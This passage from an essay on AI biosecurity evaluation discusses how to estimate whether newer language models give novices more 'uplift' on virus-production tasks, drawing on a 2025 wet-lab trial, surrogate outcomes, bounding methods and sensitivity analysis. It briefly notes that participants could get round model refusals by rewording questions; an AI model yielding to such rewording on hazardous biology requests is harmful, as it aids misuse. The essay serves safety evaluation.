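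Grading takes a lot of expert time. The trial organizer's essay, published by METR, lists as an open problem how to find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages. An AI grader would be faster but may be unreliable. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected ratings of AI-generated research ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that automated graders agreed only weakly with those ratings. Automated graders should do better on laboratory advice, because checking an answer against a key is less a matter of taste than judging whether an idea is promising. The paper also found that a small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat leading models by up to 27%, which is a reason to have experts grade a sample first.

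Even modest grading errors matter. In the earlier invented example, the source model gave correct advice half the time and the successor 80% of the time, and correct advice raised success from 5% to 40%. Suppose the grader misjudges one answer in ten, in both directions. The successor now appears to be correct 74% of the time. The old trial's success rates also move closer together, to 36.5% after advice graded correct and 8.5% after advice graded wrong. The formula then gives

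$$0.74 \times 0.365 + 0.26 \times 0.085 \approx 0.29$$

when the true figure is 33%, and predicted uplift falls from 17.5 points to about 14. Researchers who know the grader's error rates can correct for this.

### The trial behind the transcripts

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the wet-lab trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to two arms, 77 to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Over eight weeks, they worked through 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

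The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM arm did so and five in the internet arm.

| | LLM arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a non-pathogenic virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

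The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The organizers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis that pooled all five tasks after the fact estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

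*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* divides the last four tasks into 22 intermediate steps and reports that a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm completed 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because the same people go through each sequence and anyone who stops early is missing from every later step. Statistical models that account for the sequence estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

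The source model in a replay of these transcripts would be a mixture of several models, because participants could switch freely between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI products. They also gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended.

### What the notebooks added

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used the trial's records to investigate why the models had helped so little. They started with a decision that takes no manual skill. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces to join and how. A model with enough information should be able to identify the right choice.

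The trial's original coding counted 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had requested other pieces as well, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the other 29 had made a choice that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

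Excluding the people who chose wrongly raises the estimated success rate for the manual work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). With only 29 people, the higher figure is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as" 41%, since nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

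The comparison with 2026 models, which gave more accurate advice, helps estimate $P^*(z \mid do(1))$ in the transport formula for the decisions it examined. It does not measure how often people succeed after a 2026 model advises them correctly. The closest available figure is the 41%, which comes from users of the old models who made a workable choice, whatever advice they had received. Some participants may have ignored correct advice, and others may have found the answer on their own.

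A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the missing number. Suppose a 2026 model had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have finished the task, or 32% of the LLM arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm. But if none of the 31 people who chose wrongly could have managed the manual work, the total would have stayed at 12.

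### Tacit knowledge as the missing term

Where the answer lies between 12 and 25 depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. In the formula, this means $P(y \mid do(1), z)$ is low for novices even when the advice $z$ is correct. If so, a better model would add little. Others thought the 2025 models were too weak, meaning that their advice wasn't correct often enough. The overall success rate depends on both the quality of the advice and novices' ability to use it, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

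In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that the manual barrier is lower than people assume. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Their evidence is their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years and the large number of students and amateurs who learn such skills. Unlike the trial's participants, though, most students have teachers.

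The trial provides evidence for both sides. Its organizers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet arm succeeded. Only 12% of that arm produced the virus. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which suggests that they learned things from watching someone do the work that they did not learn from text.

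Part of the disagreement may come from judging the barrier by a single step or by a whole project. A 41% success rate on one manual step is high for a novice, so the barrier looks low. But if a project has three such steps and success on one doesn't affect the next, only about 7% of novices will complete all three, even with perfect advice.

Both sides also tend to assume that hands-on work stays equally difficult. If the successor could examine a photograph of someone's cells and explain what had gone wrong, it would turn some tacit knowledge into advice, and the old success rates would underestimate how often people succeed with the new model.

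### Why random access does not randomize advice

The 41% has another problem. Access was assigned at random, but the quality of the advice depended partly on how well each person asked. The 29 who made a workable choice could therefore be more able than the 31 who did not, in which case their success rate would overstate what the others could do with the same help.

The error can be large. In an invented example, half the users are skilled, and the successor helps unskilled users as much as the source model helped skilled ones.

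| | Correct advice, source model | Correct advice, successor | Success with correct advice | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled users | 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Unskilled users | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the source model, half of all users get correct advice, and four in five of those are skilled. An analyst who did not record skill would see the following success rates with and without correct advice:

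$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.44 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.02$$

A replay finds that the successor's advice is correct 80% of the time, so the formula predicts

$$0.8 \times 0.44 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.356$$

To get the right answer, work out each group's success rate and then average them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0) = 0.29$$

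Users of the source model succeeded 23% of the time. The successor therefore adds 6 points, while the naive formula predicts 12.6, more than twice as much. All the newly correct advice goes to unskilled users. It raises their success rate by 20 points, but the naive formula uses 42.

Something like this may be happening with real models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handled badly written questions much better, so people who ask poor questions probably get a disproportionate share of the new correct answers. Skill also seems to matter in the laboratory. In the trial's internet arm, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

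The second calculation works only for traits that the old trial recorded. A researcher worried about carefulness, or another trait the trial missed, could randomize the advice by giving a random half of the participants a checked, correct answer at a particular step. The difference in success between the two halves would estimate that answer's effect on success.

Data on how much people used the models can't replace such an experiment. Within the LLM arm, heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The advice may have been useless, but people who are struggling also tend to ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit.

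### When advice can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. They often want to judge a drug by a blood test because the outcome that matters takes years to appear. A measure used in this way is called a surrogate, and in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid one: once the surrogate is known, the treatment should give no further information about the outcome. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, combine this condition with a second, which they call comparability. In the notation used here, with $X$ for access, $Z$ for advice quality, $W$ for prior skill and $S$ for the switch between models, the two conditions are

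$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid Z, W \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Z, W$$

Prentice's condition, on the left, means that people with the same skill and the same quality of advice succeed equally often, whether the advice came from a model or a website. Comparability, on the right, means that such people succeed as often with the successor as with the source model. It also requires overlap, so the old trial must include people with the combinations of skill and advice quality that occur with the successor.

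If both conditions hold, researchers can use the surrogate index, a method developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. They first use the old trial to predict success from skill and advice:

$$\mu(w, z) = E[Y \mid W = w, Z = z]$$

They then apply the prediction to people in the bridging study and compare the arms:

$$U_{\text{new}} = E^*[\mu(W, Z) \mid do(1)] - E^*[\mu(W, Z) \mid do(0)]$$

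Here $Z$ can be a list of measures, such as correctness, clarity and the time a participant waited for a usable answer. Using them together in one prediction makes it less likely that part of the model's effect goes unmeasured.

The transport formula requires weaker assumptions than the surrogate index because it keeps a separate success rate for each arm, which allows for a direct effect of access. The surrogate index merges the arms, so it has more data for each estimate but depends on Prentice's condition. An unmeasured trait such as carefulness can break that condition even when access has no direct effect. People who found correct advice without an AI model were probably careful, but the model may have given correct advice to careless people too, so success after correct advice would differ between the arms.

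The wet-lab trial shows how using progress through a task as the surrogate could mislead. In the DNA assembly task, a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm completed each step before the last, but slightly fewer finished the task. The numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance, but anyone who had stopped the trial one step earlier would have reported that the models helped with that task.

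Persson and colleagues propose a test of Prentice's condition that needs only the old trial. Researchers estimate $\mu$ from part of the data, use it to predict everyone else's outcomes, and check whether the average error is zero in each arm. A clear failure counts against the surrogate, unless the prediction model is poor. Passing does not show that the surrogate will work for a new treatment. In one of their simulations, a prediction learned from two old treatments underestimated the effect of a third by 0.14, against a true value of 0.72, because the third also affected the outcome in a way that the surrogate did not capture. A successor that does some of the work itself would also affect the outcome in such a way.

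Vaccine regulators already accept this sort of reasoning, which they call immunobridging. A large trial shows that a vaccine prevents disease, and researchers work out which antibody levels correlate with protection. When the manufacturer changes the vaccine or wants to offer it to another age group, a smaller study compares antibody levels with those in the original trial. Regulators may then approve the change before another trial has counted infections. They relied on such comparisons when they extended COVID-19 vaccines from adults to children.

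Immunobridging measures the surrogate later in the causal chain than a replay does. Antibodies form in the recipient's body, so they reflect how that person responded to the dose, whereas a replay grades an answer before anyone has read it. The notebook check by Rodriguez and colleagues is more like an antibody test, because it records what participants did with the help they had. A bridging study could copy this without eight weeks in a laboratory by asking new participants to write down their plan for a step and grading the plan.

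There is also much less evidence linking surrogate to outcome for uplift. Vaccine researchers have trials with many infections, while the 41% comes from 12 successes. Immunobridging itself can also mislead when the virus changes, because antibody levels that protected people against one variant may not protect them against the next. Measuring antibodies more precisely would not reveal this failure of comparability.

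### Benchmark scores as a shortcut

A benchmark score costs less than any bridging study, and developers have one for every new model. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration between Scale AI and SecureBio, is a favourable case for testing whether the score can replace a bridging study, because its participants answered benchmark questions and no manual work came between the advice and the outcome.

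The models did well on the benchmarks, and novices who used them beat even some experts, so the scores correctly indicated the direction of the effect. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, but benchmark scores could still be a surrogate, because a surrogate need not equal the outcome. The prediction could allow for a steady shortfall.

It is hard to know whether the shortfall would stay the same with the successor. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and novices using it score 45%, and the successor scores 80% alone. If novices always get three quarters of the model's score, they will now reach 60%. If they always lose 15 points, they will reach 65%. If their own questions were what limited them, they may stay at 45%. The results from one study of one model would be consistent with all three. Scale AI concludes from its results that how people use LLMs plays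 a significant role in the risk, which gives some reason to worry about the last case.

Benchmarks were a poor guide to the results of the wet-lab trial. Its organizers had selected models that did well on biology benchmarks, and experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the LLM arm and 12% of the internet arm to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters overestimated both arms, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for anyone, which a model's benchmark scores don't measure.

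Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. When two models get nearly everything right, their scores cannot show which one gives a novice better help. A score based on the difficult tasks would be more useful, but researchers would still have to establish how it relates to what novices achieve.

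### Simulated participants

An LLM could also stand in for the novice. Persson and colleagues at Spotify developed their conditions for a similar purpose. Companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and some would like to replace the users with LLMs, using the LLM's response as a surrogate for the human one.

The researchers tried this on 417 old headline experiments from the website Upworthy, in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Real visitors' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. GPT-4o mini, asked ten times per headline to predict the click rate, gave a difference of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Calibrating the predictions on human data with flexible statistical models raised the estimates to 0.072 and 0.079 points. These were no longer statistically distinguishable from the human result,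 though they were only about two thirds as large.

Persson and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that can arise when the simulated cases differ from those used for calibration. When they calibrated on earlier headlines and predicted later ones, the bound was 3.3, which is useless for an outcome that can only lie between 0 and 1. The method did well, with an actual error of at most 0.00013, but a researcher without the human results would have known only the bound.

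In uplift studies, simulated novices could fill a gap in the replay method by reacting to the successor's answers and asking their own follow-up questions. But an LLM playing a beginner may know too much and write better questions than a beginner would. Researchers can check for this by having the simulated novices talk to the source model first. If they get correct advice 70% of the time and the trial's real participants got it 50% of the time, the simulated novices are too skilled. This check is possible only until the developer withdraws the source model.

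Simulating the laboratory results as well would be much harder to justify. Persson and colleagues conclude that verifying an effect estimated this way for a new treatment generally requires human outcomes. For a successor model, those outcomes would have to come from people using it in a laboratory.

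## Bounds on the new model's effect

The old trial may rule out some sizes of the successor's effect even before anyone has measured the final outcome for the successor's users. Partial identification is the branch of statistics for cases where data and assumptions leave more than one answer possible. It gives a range of possible answers, and the ends of that range are the bounds.

Some quantities stay uncertain in this way even after a perfect randomized trial. Suppose 40% of people succeed with a model and 20% succeed without it. The average effect is 20 points. The share of people who succeed only because of the model must be at least 20% to account for that difference, but it could be as high as 40% if everyone who succeeds with the model would have failed without it. As *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) notes, no trial can determine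 this share, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person.

The bounds would stay at 20% and 40% even with a million participants, because they reflect missing information, whereas a confidence interval reflects chance in who took part and shrinks as a study grows. Adding the assumption that the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded narrows the range to exactly 20%. The economist Charles Manski published bounds in 1990 that needed no assumptions, and much of the later work looks for believable assumptions that tighten them.

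### Bounding an untested predictive model

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) addresses a problem very close to the uplift one. A hospital has run a randomized trial of a predictive model, such as one that alerts staff when a patient's vital signs suggest sepsis. The developer then updates the model, and the hospital wants to estimate the update's effect on survival without running a second trial.

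The simplest approach assumes that a patient would fare equally well under two models that give the same output. Nercessian and colleagues (2025) use this assumption in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* to reuse data from patients whom both models flag as high-risk. The old trial already contains the evidence if the old model flagged everyone the new one flags, but the new trial has to be full size if no patient is flagged by both.

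Chen and Oberst make a weaker assumption, because staff may ignore an alert from a model that often raises false alarms and act on the same alert from a reliable one. In their causal model, $\Pi$ is the model in use, $X$ is the information about the patient, $A$ is the output, $M$ is the model's performance (a single number, such as accuracy) and $Y$ is the outcome:

$$A = \Pi(X), \qquad M = f_M(\Pi), \qquad Y = f_Y(A, X, M, \varepsilon)$$

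Here $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Performance appears in the last equation because it affects how much people trust the output. For example, staff would soon stop listening to a model that always alerts. Without the performance term, the theory would wrongly imply that a trial comparing such a model with a control arm that never alerts could evaluate any future alert system, because the two arms cover every possible output for every patient.

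The bounds rest on three further assumptions:

1. For the same patient and the same output, better performance never makes the outcome worse. Chen and Oberst call this performance monotonicity.
2. There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which people act as they would with no model at all. This allows the control arm to count as a model that never alerts.
3. The outcome has a known minimum and maximum. For survival, or for success at a task, these are 0 and 1.

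The analyst runs the new model on the old trial's patients and compares its output for each one with what the tested models gave.

| New model's output for this kind of patient | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as in at least one trial arm | Average seen in the trial | The same |
| Same as a tested model that performs equally well | Average seen with that model | The same |
| Same as a tested model that performs worse | Average seen with that model | Maximum |
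| Same as a tested model that performs better | Minimum | Average seen with that model |
| Same as one worse and one better model | Average with the worse model | Average with the better model |
| Unlike any tested model's output | Minimum | Maximum |

Averaging each column over all the patients gives the bounds for the new model. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without more assumptions. For any set of trial results, they construct two worlds that satisfy all the assumptions, one with the true value at the bottom of the range and one with it at the top.

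A trial of two models with different performance can also refute the first two assumptions. If patients for whom both models gave the same output did worse under the better model, monotonicity is false. If both models gave the neutral output and outcomes differed between the models, that output was not neutral. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models partly for this reason. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, since an assumption that holds for the tested models may fail for the next one.

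### When the more accurate model helps less

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, split into four equal groups with disease risks of 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. An alert raises survival by 50 percentage points in the three lower-risk groups but by only 10 in the highest-risk group, presumably because doctors are already watching those patients. Every alert also has a small extra benefit that grows with the model's accuracy.

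The trial has a control arm and two models, and the hospital is considering two new models. Model A alerts for the three lower-risk groups, and model B alerts for the two higher-risk groups. An alert is correct if the patient develops the disease and silence is correct if the patient does not, so their accuracies are

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5}{4} = 0.475 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.5}{4} = 0.625$$

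The remaining figures follow from the same inputs.

| | Groups that get alerts | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | None | 32.5% | 30.0% | |
| First tested model | 70% risk | 42.5% | 43.6% | |
| Second tested model | 60% and 50% risk | 37.5% | 56.9% | |
| New model A | 70%, 60% and 50% risk | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model B | 90% and 70% risk | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

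A hospital that chose by accuracy would pick model B, and survival would be 23 percentage points lower than with model A. The bounds favor model A because its lowest possible survival is almost 8 points above B's highest. With 5,000 patients, sampling error is unlikely to close that gap. Model B's range is wider because nobody in the trial saw an alert for a patient in the highest-risk group, so survival in that quarter of patients could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

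Something similar could easily happen with uplift. A successor may score higher on a benchmark because it can now answer questions that novices could already answer with a search engine, and that improvement would add little to what novices achieve.

### Using the correct answers

Updates are meant to change a model's output, so cases that no tested model covers are common, and in those cases the 2025 method allows any outcome. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, July 2026), from the same Johns Hopkins group, narrows the range by using records of the right answer. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the right answer might be the diagnosis recorded at discharge.

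The new assumption is that a correct prediction does no harm. If $z$ is the right answer for a patient and $z'$ is any wrong one, then

$$Y(\text{prediction } z) \ge Y(\text{prediction } z')$$

whatever the performance of the models that made the two predictions. Suppose the new model is right about a kind of patient where a tested model was wrong. The outcomes under the tested model are then a lower bound for the new one. If the new model is wrong where a tested model was right, the tested model's outcomes are an upper bound.

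Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues also change the assumptions about trust. They let performance differ between groups of patients, because doctors learn where a model is reliable. Trust can also do harm, because people follow a trusted model even when it is wrong. Better performance therefore improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. They think the 2025 version, in which better performance always helped, probably holds only in a narrow range of settings.

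They tried both methods on a simulation built from the records of 1,891 defendants in an American study of bail decisions. The tested model alerted judges to 28% of defendants and the new one to 80%. On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, the 2025 method gave a range 0.70 wide. Adding correctness narrowed the range to between 0.43 and 0.76, which contained the true value of 0.73. For another new model, which alerted judges to 46% of defendants, the width fell from 0.36 to 0.12. Nearly all of the improvement came from using correctness rather than from letting performance vary between groups. The judges' reactions were simulated, so the results are better evidence of how informative the bounds can be than of whether real judges satisfy the assumptions.

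The method requires knowing the right answer for most cases, and it assumes that a prediction does not change that answer. If no AI model has been tested in a trial, the method can use records from before the AI was introduced as a control arm. In two simulations of this approach, the ranges were 0.14 and 0.45 wide, and the model that raised more alerts had the wider range.

### Why a safety claim lacks an upper bound

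In an uplift study of a dangerous task, the output is the model's advice and the outcome is the user's success. The same formulas apply, but the developer hopes to prevent success. A company that wants to call its successor model safe therefore needs an upper bound on success, whereas a hospital that wants to adopt an update needs a lower bound on survival.

Monotonicity is little help with the upper bound. If the successor outperforms every tested model, the old results put a floor under its users' success but no ceiling above it. Take an invented case in which the successor gives the same advice as the source model half the time, and people who got that advice succeeded 20% of the time. In the other half of cases, its advice is unlike anything in the trial. If familiar advice works exactly as well as before, success lies between

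$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.60$$

If people also trust the successor more, they may act on familiar advice that they used to ignore. The upper limit on the success rate is then 100%, and the trial has ruled out only rates below 10%.

Adding the correctness assumption raises the lower limit. Suppose that in 30% of all cases the successor corrects wrong advice from the source model, and that people who got the wrong advice succeeded 10% of the time. They should do at least as well with correct advice, so the lower limit becomes

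$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.13$$

If 10% of the control group succeed, the successor's uplift is now at least 3 points, whereas before it could have been zero. The upper limit is unchanged, so an old trial can show that a successor is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe.

If the successor is weaker than a model in the trial, the tested model's effect gives an upper limit on the successor's. For example, a company might test its largest model and later release a smaller, cheaper version. Questions the successor answers incorrectly also give an upper limit, because people should do no better with wrong answers than others did with correct ones. Neither limit is much use for a new frontier model on questions it answers correctly.

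Assumptions about the participants can sometimes set the limit instead. In the wet-lab trial's DNA task, 12 people succeeded and 31 made a choice that could not work. If a successor had corrected those 31 choices and changed nothing else, between 12 and 43 people would have succeeded. If the 31 were also no better at the manual work than the people who chose well, the upper limit falls to the 25 calculated earlier. That assumption seems reasonable, since people who choose well probably work carefully too. The assumption that the successor would change nothing else is harder to believe, because it might also help with the manual work.

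Researchers could also set a ceiling by giving some participants an expert human tutor and assuming that no model helps more than the tutor does. That assumption is less safe than it would have been a few years ago. Zhang, Knight and colleagues cite a test of practical virology questions on which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. The assumption might still hold for manual steps after it has failed for written advice, because a tutor can demonstrate a technique by hand.

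### Whether a newer model is at least as useful

The lower bound depends on the successor being at least as useful as the source model when both give the same advice. Stronger safeguards are one reason to doubt this. Chen and Oberst also concede that a single number may be too simple to describe performance.

Refusals might fit the theory as a neutral output, after which people carry on as if they had no model. Researchers could check this by comparing people who met a refusal with similar people in the control group. The two groups would probably differ, because some people lose time arguing with the model and others may get the answer by rewording the question. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. When the researchers ran the models alone on one of the benchmarks, they scored every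 refusal as zero. A successor that refuses more often would score badly on such a test even if its users could get round the refusals, so the score could understate its usefulness to them.

Over-reliance is another reason for doubt. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew which they had. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The 75% AI raised this by 3.1 percentage points, and the 85% AI by only 2.1.

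That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, the weaker AI had a larger but only borderline significant advantage (P = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). The clearest difference was in effort. Recruiters working alone took about 20 seconds per application. Those with the 75% AI took about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI took no extra time. The almost perfect AI helped most, so any reversal is confined to the middle of the range. The experiment is weak evidence that a better AI can make people less accurate, and better evidence that an AI can become much more accurate without its users improving noticeably.

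*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found much the same with chatbots. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8%. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' own work improved steeply with training compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. But people scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

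These results support the "at least as useful" assumption reasonably well on average, because people with newer models worked faster and their work was no worse. The bounds only need the assumption to hold on average within each kind of case. Chen and Oberst state it for every individual, which is stricter than the calculation requires. The flat quality scores also suggest that success with a successor may often be near the bottom of its range. But treating this as an upper bound would be rash, because Merali's participants used text-only chatbots on tasks that mostly took under an hour, and an agent that delivers finished work leaves the user fewer chances to spoil it.

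People may also not use a newer model when it is available. Zhang, Knight and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the results did not change significantly.

On long tasks, though, a novice who has let a successor make every early decision might be less prepared for a later step where it cannot help, and comparing success on single steps would miss this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had asked an AI for direct answers later skipped 13% of problems when working without it, compared with 7% in the control group. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their starting scores were similar.

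### Conversations instead of fixed predictions

Both Johns Hopkins methods begin by running the new model on the old cases. This is easy with a predictive model because a patient's vital signs do not depend on which model receives them, and the model has only a few possible outputs and always gives the same one for the same input. With a chatbot, each question a user asks depends partly on earlier answers, so old conversations are hard to replay with a new model.

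People may also ask a better model different questions from the start. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment to measure this, in which 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target picture using older and newer image generators. The design had to allow for systems that rewrote people's prompts before generating an image, without telling them, which means two users can type the same words but send different requests to the underlying models.

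Deciding whether two models gave the same advice is even harder, because free-text answers almost never match word for word. If the analyst sorts advice only into correct and incorrect, the old trial will cover nearly every case and the bounds will be narrow, but the two categories will hide differences in clarity, as in the earlier worked example. If the analyst uses many fine categories, most of the successor's advice will be unlike anything in the trial and the bounds will approach 0% and 100%. The width of the bounds therefore depends partly on how the analyst categorizes advice, and the data cannot determine which categories are right.

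The assumption that predictions do not alter the right answer also fails in a conversation, because once someone has followed bad advice, the right next step is to repair the damage. The methods fit best where a participant faces one early decision with a few possible answers, such as which pieces of DNA to join. An analyst could bound the effect of better advice on that decision without making claims about the rest of the project.

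### How far an assumption can fail

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming that nothing has changed, which is too bold, and the often overly cautious approach of allowing any success rate from 0% to 100%. It works out how wrong an assumption would have to be before the decision changed.

In the earlier worked example, the transport formula predicted an uplift of 17.5 points by assuming that people succeed 40% of the time after correct advice from any model. The successor gave correct advice 80% of the time. If people who get that advice in fact succeed at a rate of $0.40 + \delta$, then

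$$\text{uplift} = 0.175 + 0.8\,\delta$$

Suppose a company will add stronger safeguards if uplift reaches 25 points. The predicted uplift is 17.5 points, and it stays below 25 as long as $\delta$ is less than about 9 points. The decision therefore depends on whether success after correct advice could be about 49% or more instead of 40%.

Statisticians call such a value a breakdown point. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) defines it as the largest failure of the assumption for which the range of possible effects still excludes zero. In this example, success after correct advice would have to fall by about 22 points before uplift could be zero. The conclusion that the successor gives some uplift therefore holds under a much larger error than the conclusion that its uplift is under 25 points.

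*Sensitivity analysis for transportability in multi-study, multi-outcome settings* (2023) describes two ways to handle the error. Analysts can recalculate the estimate for each of a series of fixed errors, or they can assume only that the error is no larger than some amount and report bounds. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) treats the error as a function, so it could be larger for novices than for experienced users. As the assumed error grows, the confidence interval reaches the threshold before the estimate does, so with a small trial the decision may become uncertain well before the breakdown point.

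It is still hard to say whether an error of 9 points is likely. Breaking it into parts can help. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) deals with an unmeasured trait that differs between a trial's participants and the target population. It splits the resulting error into how strongly the trait changes the effect and how much more common the trait is in one group than in the other. The same idea works for a trait of the advice. In the earlier example, people succeeded 40 points more often when correct advice was clear, and a quarter of the source model's correct advice was clear. If the share rose by 23 points, to 48%, success after correct advice would rise by

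$$0.40 \times 0.23 \approx 0.09$$

which is enough to change the company's decision. Graders can estimate the successor's share of clear answers without waiting for anyone to finish the task.

Past data can also show what size of error is realistic. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) proposes a formal way to judge this, along with an analysis of extreme scenarios. For uplift, the company can check how much success after correct advice has differed between models in earlier trials. If it has never differed by more than 3 points, an error of 9 would be surprising. If it has differed by 15, the company can't rely on the prediction of 17.5 points to rule out 25. Even a reassuring comparison covers only tested models, and the successor could differ from them by more than they differ from one another.

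## Models as versions of one treatment

Comparing the models in past trials is complicated because few trials give everyone the same one. In the wet-lab trial, for example, participants used a mixture of models, so the treatment was "access to AI", which can mean different things. Epidemiologists call such a treatment a compound treatment. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity", which a person could achieve through diet, exercise or surgery, with different effects on health.

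### Consistency and the mix of versions

The potential outcomes framework assumes consistency, which means that the result we observe for a participant who had access to AI is $Y_i(1)$. This assumption does not hold when "access" can mean several models, because the same person might succeed with one and fail with another.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) solves this by adding the version to the notation. Its example is surgery, where the result depends on who operates. $Y_i(1,k)$ is the outcome patient $i$ would have if surgeon $k$ operated, and consistency now means that we observe $Y_i(1,k)$ if surgeon $k$ did operate on that patient. For AI, $k$ covers the model together with its tools, safeguards and any standing instructions from the company.

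They prove that a randomized trial gives a valid answer even if nobody recorded the versions. It compares a world in which everyone has access, and uses whichever version they would have used, with a world in which nobody does. Average success with access is then

$$E[Y(1)] = \sum_k P(K = k)\,E[Y(1,k) \mid K = k]$$

where $K$ is the version a person would use if given access. The measured effect is therefore an average over versions, and it moves when the mix moves. Suppose 70% of people use model A and succeed 20% of the time, while 30% use model B and succeed 40% of the time. Overall success is 26%, and if 15% of the control group succeed, uplift is 11 points. A year later the shares have swapped. Success is now 34% and uplift is 19 points, although neither model has changed.

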